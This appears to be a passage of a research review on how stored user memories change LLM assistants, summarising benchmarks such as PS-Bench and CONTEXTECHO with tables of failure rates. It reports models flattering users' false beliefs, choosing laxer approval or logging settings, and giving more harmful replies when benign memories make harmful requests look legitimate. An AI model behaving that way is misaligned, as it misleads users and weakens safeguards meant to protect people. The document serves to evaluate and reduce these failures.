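| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.0% | 47.5–53.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.0% | 32.5–34.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.5% | 7.5–8.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.0% | 35.5–43.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.5% | 37.0–42.0% |

The researchers report an average failure rate of 19.3% without memory and roughly 37.5% to 44.9% with it. The columns of their table average 39.8% to 45.1%, a small discrepancy that does not affect the conclusion. The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of memory system.

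These rates don't represent everyday use, because the questions come from *PersistBench* (2026), whose stored memories all contain clearly false or extreme views. The rates without memory are also puzzling, since a model that has never seen a user's beliefs can match them only by coincidence or from hints in the question. Many of those failures are probably false positives from the judge, so the increase with memory is better evidence than either rate alone.

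The same study found that notes about a user's personality could change an agent's actions. For example, notes about a user's general impatience led agents to choose laxer validation, logging or approval settings in unrelated professional tasks. The introduction gives a failure rate of 5.1% without memory and implies a tenfold rise with it. In the detailed results, however, the rate averages about 39% without memory and 61% to 76% with it, so memory less than doubled the rate.

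Some of the effect may come from how systems write their notes. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems with simply giving the model the old chats, in which users had expressed misconceptions. The memory systems led to more sycophancy, and the step that extracts facts from the chats contributed substantially. One plausible reason is that a short note keeps the user's claim but leaves out the assistant's objection.

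Memory does not always have this effect. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine models on exam questions to which users had stated a wrong answer. Personalization did not significantly change how often eight of the models agreed with the user on philosophy questions, or how often seven of them did on law questions. On law questions, Mistral Small agreed less often with personalization (57.2%) than without it (67.8%). These questions already included the wrong belief, which may have left little for a memory to add. Zhang's questions did not mention the belief, so the memory was the model's main source for it.

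### Harmless notes and harmful requests

*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether ordinary memories of a user make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Its benchmark, PS-Bench, sends 750 harmful requests to a model with no memory and to the same model with the harmless chat history of each of ten fictional people. The figures below are the share of harmful replies, averaged over eight kinds of harm, with three notes retrieved from memory per request.

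| Model | No memory | Lowest of five memory systems | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% | 30.9% |

The researchers call the cause intent legitimation. For example, a note about hiking trips makes a request about starting fires look like a question about campfires. When they added harmless conversations on one theme, such as money worries, harmful replies increased mainly for requests related to that theme. Mem0, which stores more abstract notes, increased harmful replies the least on four of the five models, but A-Mem increased them less than Mem0 on GPT-4o. Adding an explicit personality profile to the notes raised GPT-4o-mini's rate of harmful replies by a further 6 to 7 points.

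Increasing $k$, the number of notes retrieved, also raised the rate of harmful replies. With a system called LDAgent, GPT-4o-mini gave harmful replies to 25.1% of requests with one note, 28.1% with three, 30.2% with five and 31.2% with ten. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), which measures sycophancy and irrelevant personalization, calls the effect of $k$ marginal because scores varied with a standard deviation of at most 4%. The four LDAgent rates have a standard deviation of only 2 to 3 points, yet they rise at every step. A standard deviation cannot distinguish a steady trend from random variation, so a tester should plot the rate against $k$.

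PS-Bench also gives results for each fictional person on harder requests written to suit that person's life. With Qwen3-235B, averaged over three memory systems, the share of harmful replies ranged from 13.9% for Evan, whose chats are mostly routine, to 37.1% for Deborah, who has lost people close to her and relies on the assistant emotionally. Part of this gap comes from the requests, which were different for each person. Without any memory, the same requests got harmful replies 6.6% of the time for Evan and 15.8% for Deborah, so memory added 7.3 percentage points for Evan and 21.3 for Deborah.

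Across the ten people, the increase averaged 14.1 points with a standard deviation of 4.7. Each person had nearly 200 requests, so chance would produce a spread of about 3 points if replies were independent. Subtracting the variances gives a true standard deviation between users of roughly 3.6 points. Users therefore do differ, though much less than in product B, and ten people are too few to rule out a badly affected minority. The effect also depends on the model. With GPT-4o-mini, Joanna had the largest increase (12.3 points), Deborah's was 7.3, and Evan had none.

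### Drift within a conversation and across conversations

A model's behavior can change during a long conversation, as its own earlier replies and the user's reactions fill the prompt. That effect ends when the user opens a new chat, unless the assistant has saved something. To separate it from the effect of stored memory, a tester can use the same probe at the start of a chat and far into one, with and without a stored memory, and compare a measure such as the flattery rate.

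| | Empty memory | Stored memory |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 5% | 9% |
| After 100 turns | 12% | 14% |

Drift across conversations is 4 points, the difference in the first row. Drift within a conversation is 7 points without a memory and 5 with one.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, measured drift within long programming sessions. They copied a real Claude Code session of 1,242 user turns at 12 points, asked each copy an unrelated question, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect later measurements. When asked for its favorite programming language, for example, a model in its usual assistant manner says it has no preferences, while one that has drifted might name Python. A judge scored how assistant-like each answer was, from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared each answer with one given after filler text of the same length.

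The score fell by at least 0.30 in 17 of 23 models. It fell by 0.83 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and hardly at all in Claude Opus 4.1. All 23 models read a session that Claude had produced, so the drift in most of them came after reading another model's work.

Ding and colleagues then collected 57 sessions and measured Claude Sonnet 5 on them. Drift was already present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. Compaction, in which the software condenses a long session to save space, had almost no effect on drift across 169 cases. The average gap was only 0.165 with the main judge, and its direction varied with the judge used. The ranking of models was more stable across judges than the size of the drift.

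A single reminder of about 78 tokens brought scores close to the maximum on nearly all the models. It describes the model as an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, then shows a required output format. Because the reminder nearly dictates the answers the judge rewards, high scores afterwards prove little. On other formatting tasks, a reminder with the same structure but no mention of the assistant's identity worked just as well. Ding and colleagues conclude that the reminder is a general reset, not a specific cure for drift.

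A concession in one conversation can become permanent if the assistant writes it down. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) gives the example of a user who insists that throwing away belongings is never right. The assistant notes in her profile that she prefers a keep-everything method, then relies on that note in a later chat, where it cannot see the original argument. The benchmark has 1,600 such tasks. The follow-up questions led to failures in 35.6% of runs even with no saved note, so a tester who skipped the empty-memory comparison would blame the memory for failures that happen without it.

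The stored picture of the user can also drift while the user stays the same. In Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, a system holds a probability $b(v)$ for each preference $v$ the user might have and updates it after every message:

$$b_t(v) \propto b_{t-1}(v)\,e^{\,g_t\,\Delta_t(v)}$$

Here $\Delta_t(v)$ is how strongly the latest message suggests $v$, and the gate $g_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much that evidence counts. Suppose the system is 90% sure that a user is vegetarian, and she makes three passing remarks about how good steak smells, each with a strength of 1 in favor of "not vegetarian." With the gate fully open, the probability that she is vegetarian falls to 77%, 55% and then 31%. With the gate shut, it stays at 90%, even if she really has started eating meat. The paper's method therefore learns when to accept evidence, when to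 wait for more and when to ignore it.

The researchers tested their method on PERSIST, a set of conversations in which the user first establishes a preference, then gives ambiguous hints, and finally pressures the model, for example with urgency or appeals to authority. The method placed 10.1% of its probability on wrong preferences, compared with 12.6% for the best competing method on the same small Llama model. This is a modest gain on a benchmark that the same team designed. The method wrongly accepted conflicting evidence in 11.6% of cases when the user had already established a preference and in 20.9% when the pressure came first. It may therefore be worth probing a user's early conversations more often than later ones.

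### Privacy and wanted differences

Running probes on real memories means processing some of the most personal text a company holds. The students in Jain's study consented, could delete any exchange and were promised that their individual queries would stay confidential. Only six deleted anything, for a total of 14 queries, but people with sensitive histories may be less willing to join such a study. A developer could run the probes automatically, keep only the scores and publish only group figures. Scores can still reveal private information, since an unusually high rate of emotional replies may mean that a user's memories describe a crisis. Using invented people avoids this privacy problem, but they may not resemble the users who are worst affected.

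Memory is meant to make an assistant behave somewhat differently for each user. A user who asked for blunt criticism should get it, and a beginner should get longer explanations than an expert. A large difference between two users' assistants therefore can't be judged good or bad until someone decides which behaviors should vary. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) offers a usable dividing line by treating memory as a fault when the model relies on a stored belief in a task that calls for evidence, updated information, or limiting the belief to the situation it came from. By that rule, two users who ask whether a vaccine is safe may get different wording but should get the same facts.

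Failures are harder to identify with private data. In one PS-Bench probe, the user asks which home address the assistant has on record, and an assistant that reveals it fails. The answer is useful if the account's owner is asking, but it is a leak if someone else has picked up her phone. The probe's text is the same in both cases, so a tester cannot tell from the reply alone whether it is a leak.

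When assistants are meant to behave differently for each user, their behavior should be compared with each user's own choices. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) had models decide what data to share for 14,682 pairs of users and tasks, then compared the decisions with what each user had chosen. Personalization modestly improved average agreement, but the effect varied substantially between users. A developer could apply the same comparison to flattery by asking users how much criticism they want before testing the assistant. This would identify assistants that had become more flattering than their users asked for, but some users may ask for flattery, so the developer would still need a limit that applies to everyone.
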